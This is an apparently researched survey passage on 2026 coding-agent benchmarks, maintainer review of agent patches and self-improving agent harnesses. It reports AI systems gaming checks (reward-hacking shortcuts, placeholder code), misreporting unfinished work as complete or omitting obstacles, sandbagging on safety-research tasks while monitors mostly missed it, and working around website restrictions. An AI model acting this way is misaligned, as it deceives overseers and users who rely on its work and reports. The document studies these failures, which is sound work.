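*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests how well agents extend a program after finishing the first version. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 steps on one codebase. In one chain, the agent writes an interpreter for the programming language Lua 5.1 and then updates it to 5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5. Each later step starts from the code the agent left after the previous step, even if that step failed. The agent has two to four hours per step. Most steps also test whether what worked before still works. A chain counts as solved only if every step passes.

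Nine models attempted each chain four times in November 2026.

| Model | Chains solved | Steps passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.1% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 36.7% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6.5% | 35.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.0% | 24.4% |
| MiMo 2.6 Pro | 2.9% | 22.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.4% | 13.9% |

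The first two models are effectively tied, since their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. Thirty-eight of the chains went unsolved by every model in every attempt. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved 15 of 17 Zero2Repo tasks a month earlier, solved only 6.9% of the chains. One reason for the lower score is the number of steps in a chain, and another is that the steps are larger. The first step of one chain is to write an interpreter for the PHP language, and the reference solution for that step has about 37,000 lines.

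The standard also varies between kinds of work. In eighteen chains, the agent has to speed up parts of an existing library, and it passes a step only if its code is faster than the reference solution. In 88% of the failed steps on these chains, the code gave correct results but wasn't fast enough. The nine models did worst on chains like the Lua one, where a program has to follow successive versions of a language or standard, and solved only 2.9% of those overall.

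### Do errors compound?

If each step succeeds with probability *q*, regardless of what happened earlier, an agent completes a chain of *n* steps with probability *qⁿ*. Even an agent that passes 95% of its steps would then finish only 60% of ten-step chains. Working backwards, a solve rate of 18.5% on ten-step chains would require

*q* = 0.185^(1/10) ≈ 0.84,

or 84% success per step. Claude Opus 5.5 passed only 56.8%. With independent steps, that rate would solve about 2% of the benchmark's chains, given their actual lengths. It solved about nine times as many, so its failures must be concentrated in some runs and nearly absent from others.

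Zeng and colleagues' data show this concentration directly. Across all the models, a step succeeded 70.2% of the time after a passed step and 14.1% after a failed one. Part of this gap surely arises because a bad early design or an unfixed bug spoils later work. But the figures also combine nine models and 69 chains of very different difficulty, which would produce a gap even if no error carried over. Suppose half of the runs have an 80% chance of passing each step, the other half have a 10% chance, and steps within a run are independent. A step would then succeed 72% of the time after a pass and 23% after a failure.

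Results from one 14-step chain suggest that both explanations may be partly true. The agent writes a tool that processes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain, then updates it for 13 later versions of the rules. Of the 36 runs, 15 passed the first step, and between 13 and 16 passed each of the next six. Steadily accumulating errors should have lowered the number of passes over those steps. The number fell later, to between 3 and 6 in the last three steps, which introduced new cryptography and new types of transaction. Three runs passed the thirteenth step, and the same three passed all 14. The later steps may have been harder in themselves, or weaknesses in the older code may have begun to cause failures.

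Many chains also fail before the agent has much code of its own to build on. During the first fifth of the steps, only 34.9% of runs had passed everything so far, and for every model the sharpest drop came between the first and second fifths. In the chains that start from nothing, the agent has to build a complete working system in the first step, so that step may be the hardest.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by starting agents at a later step from correct code and measuring how much better they do. Zeng and colleagues plan to do this but haven't yet. A related benchmark, SlopCodeBench, gives a partial answer. On Snorkel AI's published leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra solves 32% of the stages when each is scored in isolation, but only 16% on the strict score, which also requires all earlier tests to pass. So in about half of the stages it appears to solve, the program fails an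 earlier test. The scores don't show how many of its other failures also come from earlier errors.

### Why the runs fail

The studies differ on how often agents run out of time. Desai and colleagues attribute 31% of the SWE-Marathon failures they could classify to timeouts. In Multi-step SWE, Zeng and colleagues found that only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the limit. For six of the nine models, the median failed step used 24% to 37% of the time allowed. The setups may explain part of the difference. Agents in Multi-step SWE can check a timer, while those in SWE-Marathon don't know the limit. Terminus 2 also produced 63 of the 83 timeouts that Desai and colleagues examined closely, and about a third of its tool calls repeated an earlier one.

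They also seem to disagree about how often agents stop too early. In Multi-step SWE, agents reported 52% of the failed steps as complete without mentioning any fault. In another 26%, they named failing checks or missing features and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Desai and colleagues put only 7.6% of failures under "premature termination". But their largest category, at 42%, is submitted code that doesn't work, which could easily include cases where an agent stopped early with a bug it never noticed. Desai and colleagues also found signs of inadequate checking in all but two of the 526 failures. Another 15% of the failures involved attempts to cheat.

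Stronger models make different kinds of mistakes from weaker ones. Xu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 classify 3,603 failed targets in RoadmapBench. For Seed-2.0-Pro, the weakest model, 72% of the failures were programs that didn't build or features that were missing altogether. For Claude Opus 4.6, 58% were finished features that behaved incorrectly. These errors are harder for an agent to notice because nothing visibly breaks.

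In Multi-step SWE, passing and failing runs of the same step by the same model lasted about equally long, so more time would not necessarily help. The runs differed mainly in what the agents checked their work against. In a successful run on a chain about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent set of conformance tests and fixed the bugs they revealed. In a failed run, Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against one other program.

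An agent's own tests are a weak substitute, because they repeat its misunderstandings. While building a mail server, Qwen 3.8 Max put a command's arguments in the wrong order to satisfy its own test, although the official standard was in its workspace. Public tests can mislead an agent too. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a layout engine for web pages that passed every public test but incorrectly sized "floats", which are boxes that text flows around. The public tests had 2 cases with floats, while the hidden tests had 22.

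An agent's own report is therefore weak evidence that the work is finished. When agents in Multi-step SWE reported a step complete and named no problem, the step failed 57% of the time, compared with 65% for all steps. Claude Opus 5.5's reports of this kind were more reliable, but 26% were still wrong.

### Fully solved or mostly right

The same run can look like a failure or a near success, depending on which score is used. The table shows four configurations from Zero2Repo, with averages calculated from the published results for each task.

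| Model and harness | Tasks fully solved | Average share of hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 of 17 | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code | 11 of 17 | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode | 9 of 17 | 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 9 of 17 | 91.2% |

The first three models have nearly the same partial-credit scores, but their strict scores are far apart. The last two have the same strict score, although Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 92% of the tests on every task and GPT-6 Sol twice passed fewer than half. An agent can also score zero because it left nothing to test. Of the 172 unsuccessful runs in Zero2Repo, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests, but 51 never received a complete result, mostly because the agent ran out of time or quit without submitting anything.

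Yang, Lieret and colleagues prefer the strict score for ProgramBench because even one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw. But the flaw can also be minor. MirrorCode doesn't count the gotree program that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt as solved, though it passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on an unusual case in a rarely used command. The strict score also depends on the number of tests. If a program had an independent 99.9% chance of passing each test, it would pass every test in ProgramBench's smallest suite (224 tests) 80% of the time, in a suite of 770 tests 46% of the time, and in the largest suite (14,645 tests) practically never.

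The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. On RoadmapBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 20.9% of the upgrades and DeepSeek V4 Pro completed 18.3%. With partial credit for each target met, weighted by its complexity, DeepSeek led by 48.6% to 43.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first on both scores, with 39.1% of upgrades completed and 69.2% with partial credit. The completion rate is the better guide for a team that needs a release it can ship without further work. If a programmer will finish the job, the partial-credit score is more relevant, though it doesn't show how long the remaining targets would take.

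## 2026: work that passes its tests but falls short

Most of the benchmarks described so far count a job as done when the program passes a set of tests. Tests only check what the program does on the inputs somebody chose, so passing them is weak evidence that other programmers could accept the code and build on it. An agent may also pass the tests without solving the problem, or do something along the way that nobody wanted.

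### Patches that maintainers would reject

METR (2026) asked four open-source maintainers, the programmers who review pull requests and decide which ones to merge, to review 296 patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers work on three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and those three supply 95 of its 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

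The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as they usually would, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. METR made the review slightly easier for the agents by removing leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a good pull request normally includes.

METR also resubmitted 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all merged at the time, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. Even with this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below the test scores (35 points without it), and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

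Which figure is better depends on why the maintainers rejected the human patches. If they were just inconsistent, the adjustment is right. If they found real faults, the human patches are a weak standard for comparison, and the larger gap better indicates how often an agent's patch could be merged unchanged.

The maintainers gave the main reason for each rejection. Some patches were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the reported problem, so the tests had missed real bugs as well as poor style. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude Opus 4's patches were hardly more acceptable overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in that respect.

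The tests could also have been too strict, making the agents look worse than they were. METR checked 31 failed patches from 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch.

The study gave agents one attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise, so it doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The tasks were also small, with human patches changing about 17 lines on average. METR found some sign that acceptance was improving more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year. But when it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is not evidence of a difference.

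### FrontierCode: grading by the maintainers' rules

Cognition, the company behind Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also gets the project's guidelines on testing and style, and must work out the rest from the code, as a new contributor would.

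For every task, the maintainer lists requirements and marks some as blockers, meaning that failing to meet them would stop a merge. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the requirements it meets.

| Requirement | Check |
|---|---|
| The patch solves the problem | Run hidden tests. For open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts them to details such as the agent's function names |
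| The project still builds and follows its style rules | Run the project's own commands |
| The agent's new tests are useful | Run them on the old code, where they must fail |
| The patch changes only what it needs to | Limit the files and the number of lines it may change |
| The code suits the project | A language model reviews it against written criteria |

The third check works because a test that passes on the old code can't be detecting the bug.

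In one task, the agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING`, which prints warnings to the error stream, and use it for every warning in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly to the error stream. The output is the same, so ordinary tests miss the fault. But if a programmer later changed the function to also save warnings to a file, only the first line of each long warning would be saved. The maintainer made this a blocker, so a patch with this fault, which might take a minute to correct, scores the same as a patch that doesn't work.

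In June 2026, Opus 4.8 was the best model, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. Cognition emphasized the last figure. The three scores imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. Because the 13.4% comes from unusually hard tasks, it doesn't estimate how much of an agent's everyday work a maintainer would accept.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of FrontierCode in October. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, and it has 43% more blockers than the original. Many of the new requirements concern thoroughness, meaning things an agent should infer without being told. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the agent should fix both.

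| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

The two leading models lost about 10 points each, while the other four lost between 19 and 27. So models that looked nearly equal on the older version differ considerably on larger jobs with more unstated requirements, though the scores don't show whether the larger jobs or the additional unstated requirements contributed more to the gap.

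Cognition, which sells a coding agent, reports that FrontierCode's false positive rate, the rate at which it accepts wrong solutions, is 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's. Outsiders have trouble checking the figure because Cognition chose not to publish the original tasks, to keep them out of training data. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info".

### The cost of code that nobody tidies

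Neither study follows the code after the merge, when its faults create more work. If an agent writes the same logic in three places, a later fix has to be made in all three. Test scores don't reveal such surplus code. Cursor's two SQLite rebuilds planned by Claude Fable 5 both scored 100%, although one was more than six times as long as the other.

Agents can do some of the cleanup, as in Carlini's compiler project, or avoid much of the duplication by sharing design decisions, as Cursor's newer team did. But each is a single project run by a company that sells the agents, so they are weak evidence about what happens to agent-written code over several years of ordinary maintenance.

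### Passing the check without doing the job

Reward hacking is the use of a trick to pass the check, whereas a patch that a maintainer would reject is usually an honest attempt. Desai and colleagues looked for reward hacking in all 1,300 runs of SWE-Marathon, their benchmark of very long jobs. They used a language model to help analyze the record of each run and to give the run a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A score of 0.3 marked the first suspicious action, such as probing the scoring program or opening a file containing a solution. A score of 0.85 or more meant the submitted work contained a deliberate way around the check.

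By this measure, agents tried a shortcut in 13.8% of the runs and submitted one in 10.2%, or 132 runs. The benchmark's designers guard against shortcuts such as reading hidden answers, finding a finished solution online, and calling the program that the agent is supposed to replace. For example, an agent asked to write a decompressor could pass the files to one already installed. The output would be correct, but the agent would have written almost nothing. In some more elaborate attempts, the program had a valid structure but took its answers from a list of the hidden tests.

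None of the 132 submissions earned any credit. Before adding a task to the benchmark, the researchers had an agent try to cheat on it, and revised the task if the agent succeeded. During the runs, the harness blocked some ways of cheating and scanned for programs posing as the agent's own work. On some tasks, another agent then operated the finished product to see whether it worked. These precautions seem to have been effective, but the audit could only find shortcuts that left a trace. It might have missed an agent that fitted its code to the visible tests, so the true rate of cheating is probably higher, and a few attempts may have succeeded.

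The rate also varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 submitted a shortcut in 26% of its runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and together they accounted for 96 of the 132 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 0.5% of its runs and MiniMax M2.7 in none. The harness seems to matter too. Of the GPT-5.5 failures that the researchers classified, 57% were reward hacking in the Terminus 2 harness, compared with 24% in Codex. These differences suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce shortcuts, even though long, difficult jobs give an agent more time and more reason to look for them.

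Benchmarks with weaker defenses can count false successes. Desai and colleagues cite research that found exploitable checks in more than 15% of the tasks in five major benchmarks for terminal agents. In METR's tests, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. If an agent seemed to complete half of these tasks and 16% of those successes were false, its true success rate would be 42%.

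Ordinary projects rarely have defenses like SWE-Marathon's. The agents porting Bun satisfied the compiler with empty placeholders, and they stopped only because Sumner was watching and made the reviewing agents stricter.

### Actions and effort that nobody asked for

An agent can also cause harm while producing acceptable code. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. The company called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

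The opposite problem is an agent that holds back without telling anyone. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities work. The company also reported that its monitors mostly missed the difference.

### Work judged by the people who need it

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its staff's own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and building interactive data tools. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt without help. The graders used the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

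In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. Epoch AI would have rejected every one of the products or sent it back for revision. In November the company tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and again none met its standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

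The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. For example, while running a small experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code ran without trouble, and it would probably have passed a test that checked only the code.

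The requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so a score of 65% doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job. Eleven tasks at one research organization are also a narrow sample, and employees rarely have to get everything right on the first attempt. Models have made some progress since February, when they failed every task that one Epoch AI researcher took from his own job. By October, Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

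Researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities found the same gap between mostly correct work and finished work on a much larger set of software tasks. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports that they started from 26,314 real sessions with coding agents and picked out requests that had gone badly, for instance when the user had to rephrase them repeatedly or undo the agent's changes by hand. Experts turned these into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden requirements, about 8.5 per task.

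GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 69.9% of the requirements on average but completing only 26.4% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 followed with 66.1% and 18.3%. If GPT-6 Astra's failures had been spread evenly and independently over the requirements, it would have completed only about 5% of the tasks, so it must have handled some kinds of request well and others badly. It completed 41% of the tasks that required a local change, often based on an image, recording or document, but 17.9% of those that required coordinated changes across a repository. The sample overstates how often agents disappoint their users because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble.

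### Whether better checks and newer models close the gap

These problems may be temporary. Developers can write better tests, have a separate agent review the work, or wait for the next model, and there is some evidence that each of these helps.

There is a strong case for better tests on benchmarks. SWE-Marathon's precautions stopped every shortcut the researchers found, but they took a lot of work to build, and few companies could spend 40 hours on the checks for one change, as Cognition's maintainers did. Stricter tests can also reject good work. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that is equally correct. Close inspection often finds gaps even in expert code. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project merged, and in one case an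 agent auditing the tasks found a security hole in the merged version.

Separate reviewers help most when they can run the program or compare it with something reliable. Anthropic's evaluator agent found faults that the builder missed, but only after its developers made it stricter. A reviewer that mostly reads the code can become one more check for the agent to satisfy. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wants something else. This is one commentator's impression, but training against automatic scores would be expected to have this effect.

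Newer models have clearly become better at producing working code. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test with 65 changes that the data company's engineers had already merged, nearly all of them in a private codebase with 17 million lines of code, excluding tests. Claude Opus 5, running in a harness that Snowflake built, solved 62 of them at least once in three attempts. The models are unlikely to have seen this code in training, so memorized fixes probably don't explain the result. The agents still struggled with changes that involved two programming languages, passing 55% of attempts at those that spanned Java and C++, compared with 80% for Java alone. Hidden tests alone decided what counted as solved, so we don't know how many of Opus 5's solutions Snowflake's engineers would have merged.

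Code quality is probably the easiest of these problems to reduce. Maintainers can write down many of their standards, developers can train models on them, and METR's review already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had improved mainly in code quality. Honest reporting is harder to count on, because a test that scores only the finished code gives an agent no reason to mention what it couldn't do. According to OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Programmers who rely on the newer models' reports may therefore learn less about what still needs fixing.

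## 2023 to 2026: agents that write their own tools and harnesses

When an agent keeps failing at a type of task, its developers can wait for a better model or improve the instructions, tools and harness around the current one. Agents now make many of these improvements themselves, from leaving notes for the next session to rewriting their own source code, without changing the model's weights.

### Notes and skills

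Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, stored its skills as programs. It had GPT-4 write a small program for a task, ran the program in the game, and sent any errors back to the model for another attempt. When the program worked, Voyager saved it with a description. For each new task, it retrieved the saved programs whose descriptions best matched the task. New programs could call old ones, so a program for making a pickaxe could reuse one for chopping wood.

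Much of what an agent learns about a software project is hard to express as a program, such as which of two libraries the team prefers. Today's coding agents therefore store most of it as text. An instruction file holds a project's standing rules, and the harness loads it at the start of every session. A skill file explains how to do one kind of job, such as publishing a release, and may come with scripts. The agent opens the file only when that job comes up, so it takes up little of the context window the rest of the time.

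People write many of these files, but agents can write and correct them too, as Cursor's agents did with their Field Guide. *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (Willison, 2026) describes how Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, keeps a text file of memories for each channel, which every session in the channel can add to.

A growing file of lessons may worsen the performance of a model that no longer needs them. The Claude Code team cut the harness's built-in instructions, or system prompt, by 80% for Anthropic's newest models after finding that examples made these models less creative and that strict rules could clash with a user's request. OpenAI reported that shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and lowered costs by 33 to 67% in a sample of its internal coding tests.

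### Tools made during a job

In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent write new tools while it was fixing a bug. Xia had earlier led the work on Agentless, which did not let the model do this. The new system starts from mini-SWE-agent, a harness of about 100 lines that offers only terminal commands. Its two changes are opening instructions on how to write a tool as a script and a reminder after every step to consider whether a new or better tool would help.

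Many of the tools resemble the ones that SWE-agent's designers wrote by hand in 2024. For example, one agent wrote an editing script that prints a warning when it finds no text to replace. A standard terminal command for replacing text reports success even then, so the model may mistake a failed edit for a successful one. Other tools suit a single project, such as a script that makes a library catalog's data files readable.

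The table compares the system with plain mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Terminal commands only | With self-made tools | Cost per task, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 / $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 / $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 / $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 / $0.48 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they cost little. Self-made tools also did slightly better than a fixed set on SWE-bench Pro, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% of the tasks with tools it wrote itself and 43.6% with SWE-agent, which has nearly 7,000 lines of code, including its tools. The difference is 16 tasks out of 731, so it may be partly chance.

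The gains may not have come from the tools themselves. On a sample of 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with terminal commands alone, 64% with instructions for making tools, and 76% with both the instructions and the reminder. The reminder raised the number of tools only slightly, from 2.9 to 3.3 per task. It may have helped mainly by making the model stop and think about its progress, though it could also have led to better tools.

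Weak models can do worse with this freedom. GPT-5 nano's score on the same sample fell from 44% to 14%, because it didn't understand what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop.

### OpenAI's product with no hand-written code

Live-SWE-agent discards its tools after each task, but a team that works on one product for months can keep its tools. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that started with an empty repository in late August 2025 and decided that nobody would write any code by hand.

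Codex wrote the application, its tests, the documentation, the release scripts and the monitoring dashboards. It also wrote the first version of AGENTS.md, the file of instructions Codex follows when working in the repository. After five months the repository had about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Three engineers, and later seven, directed the work and averaged 3.5 pull requests each per day. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that the job took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand.

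Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and information to work toward large goals. When it failed, the engineers usually worked out what was missing and had Codex write it, instead of just telling it to try harder.

| Recurring problem | What the team had Codex add |
|---|---|
| People couldn't test changes as fast as Codex made them | A separate running copy of the application for each change, which Codex operates through a browser |
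| Codex couldn't see how the running program behaved | Temporary logs and performance data for each copy, which Codex can search |
| A single long instruction file crowded out the task and went out of date | A file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of documents, with automatic checks and an agent that looks for outdated pages |
| Decisions existed only in chats or people's heads | Written records in the repository |
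| Parts of the program began to depend on each other in disorderly ways | Fixed layers in each part of the program, with automatic checks on which layers may use which |
| Codex copied bad patterns from existing code | Written principles, and background agents that look for violations and propose small fixes |

With the performance data, an engineer could ask for a startup time under 800 milliseconds, and Codex could measure whether it had succeeded. The engineers had been spending every Friday, a fifth of their time, cleaning up after Codex. The background agents in the last row of the table replaced that work, and the engineers could review most of the agents' fixes in under a minute.

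A lesson often began as documentation and became code if the documentation wasn't enough. Suppose Codex writes code that wrongly guesses which fields another service's data contains. After a user reports the crash, an engineer has Codex fix the bug and add a rule to the documentation that code must check incoming data when it arrives. If later agents overlook the rule, Codex writes a *linter*, a program that checks source code for forbidden patterns without running it. The linter rejects any change that breaks the rule, with an error message that includes instructions for fixing it. An agent sees the instructions only when it needs them, so they take up no context before then.

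By February 2026, Codex could take a single request and reproduce the bug, record a video of it, fix the code, record a second video, open a pull request, answer comments and merge the change. Some runs lasted more than six hours. People could review the pull requests but didn't have to, and other agents did most of the reviewing. Pull requests averaged about 670 lines, and each engineer would have had to read more than 2,000 lines a day to check them all.

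Lopopolo was surprised that throughput rose as the team grew. The accumulated tools may explain this, but OpenAI also released stronger coding models during those months. As with the ports of Bun and the Copilot runtime, nobody did the work by hand to check the estimated time savings. Lopopolo warns that the results depend heavily on this repository's tools, and that nobody knows whether such a codebase will stay coherent over several years.

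### SICA: an agent that edits its own code

At OpenAI, people decided which failures needed a new tool. In two research systems from 2025, software made that decision and the agent rewrote its own harness.

Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe one called SICA. In each round, the best version so far studies the results of all earlier versions, thinks of an improvement and edits its own code. SICA then tests the new version on a fixed set of tasks. It judges versions by a mixture of accuracy, cost and speed:

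*U* = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost ÷ $10) + 0.25 × (1 − time ÷ 300 seconds).

The formula counts cost only up to $10 per task and time only up to 300 seconds, and a timeout halves the result. It can favor a less accurate agent. An agent that scores 0.5 at $2 and 120 seconds per task gets a result of 0.60, while one that scores 0.6 at $4 and 180 seconds gets 0.55.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, SICA's score on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. Progress was uneven, with scores of 44%, 27%, 53% and 51% in the last four rounds. Part of the gain came from speed. The harness stopped every attempt after five minutes, and the first version could edit files only by overwriting them whole, which was slow. SICA soon wrote itself faster editing tools.

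SICA improved very little on difficult math and science questions. Its reasoning model, o3-mini, scored 87% and 79% alone on the two tests, while the first version of the agent averaged 76%. The researchers suspect that some of the reasoning steps SICA added interfered with the model's own reasoning. They also had trouble getting SICA to come up with good new ideas, and it often followed an early bad idea with several variations on it.

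### The Darwin Gödel Machine

SICA always builds on its best version, so it may abandon a change that would have paid off later. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep weaker versions as well. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change on a benchmark instead. Their system works as follows:

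1. *Start the archive.* The archive begins with one simple agent, which can run terminal commands and view or overwrite whole files.
2. *Choose a parent.* The system picks an agent from the archive at random, favoring those with high scores and few children.
3. *Propose a change.* OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement, in the form of a GitHub issue.
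4. *Self-edit.* The parent makes this change to its own code, which produces a child.
5. *Test.* The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it passes this basic check, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents continue to 200.
6. *Keep.* The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The parent's chance of selection depends on its score *α*, between 0 and 1, and the number *n* of its children that can still edit code. Its weight is

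*w* = [1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−10(*α* − 0.5)))] × [1 ÷ (1 + *n*)],

and its probability of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor rises steeply for scores around 50%. The second halves the weight after one child and cuts it to a fifth after four. In an archive of three agents, the rule would work like this:

| Agent | Score | Children | Weight | Chance of selection |
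|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 69% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 6% |

Agent A has the best score, but the system has already tried four changes to it, so B is more likely to be the next parent.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of a set of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score on all tasks rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Among other changes, the agents learned to view selected lines, replace exact pieces of text, and make several attempts at a task before choosing one.

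Zhang and colleagues also ran three simpler versions, using the smaller set of Polyglot tasks on which the full system reached 38%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always chooses the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row is the most direct test of compounding. When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so about two-thirds of the full system's gain didn't require the agents to get better at improving themselves. The other 11 points suggest that they did. A plausible reason, given in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), is that a better way of inspecting a repository also helps an agent inspect its own code. But the full run cost more than twice the control's roughly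 $10,000, and Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs on SWE-bench. They did repeat the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with little variation.

A high score doesn't guarantee that an agent will have good descendants. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reports that work on a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, found this mismatch, so that system guides its search by how well an agent's descendants perform. The Darwin Gödel Machine also can't change its own rules for choosing parents and keeping children. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a later system called Hyperagents can edit its own procedure for making modifications.

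Xia and colleagues compared these systems on the same 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. SICA solved 30, the Darwin Gödel Machine 32 and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 34, while Live-SWE-agent solved 39 without any search beforehand. Sixty tasks are too few to rank the systems reliably, but the result gives little reason to spend $22,000 on a search when a short reminder might work as well.

### Searching for a better harness

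Many 2026 systems use a strong agent to improve a separate agent's harness. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 for this. The strong agent can read the source code, scores and complete records of every harness tried so far, and it typically opens 82 files before proposing the next harness. A run tests about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

The editor seems to do better with the complete records. In a search for a better text classifier, the best harness scored 56.7% when the editor could read everything, 41.3% when it had only the code and scores, and 38.7% when it also had summaries of the records. As with compaction, a summary can leave out the detail that explains a failure.

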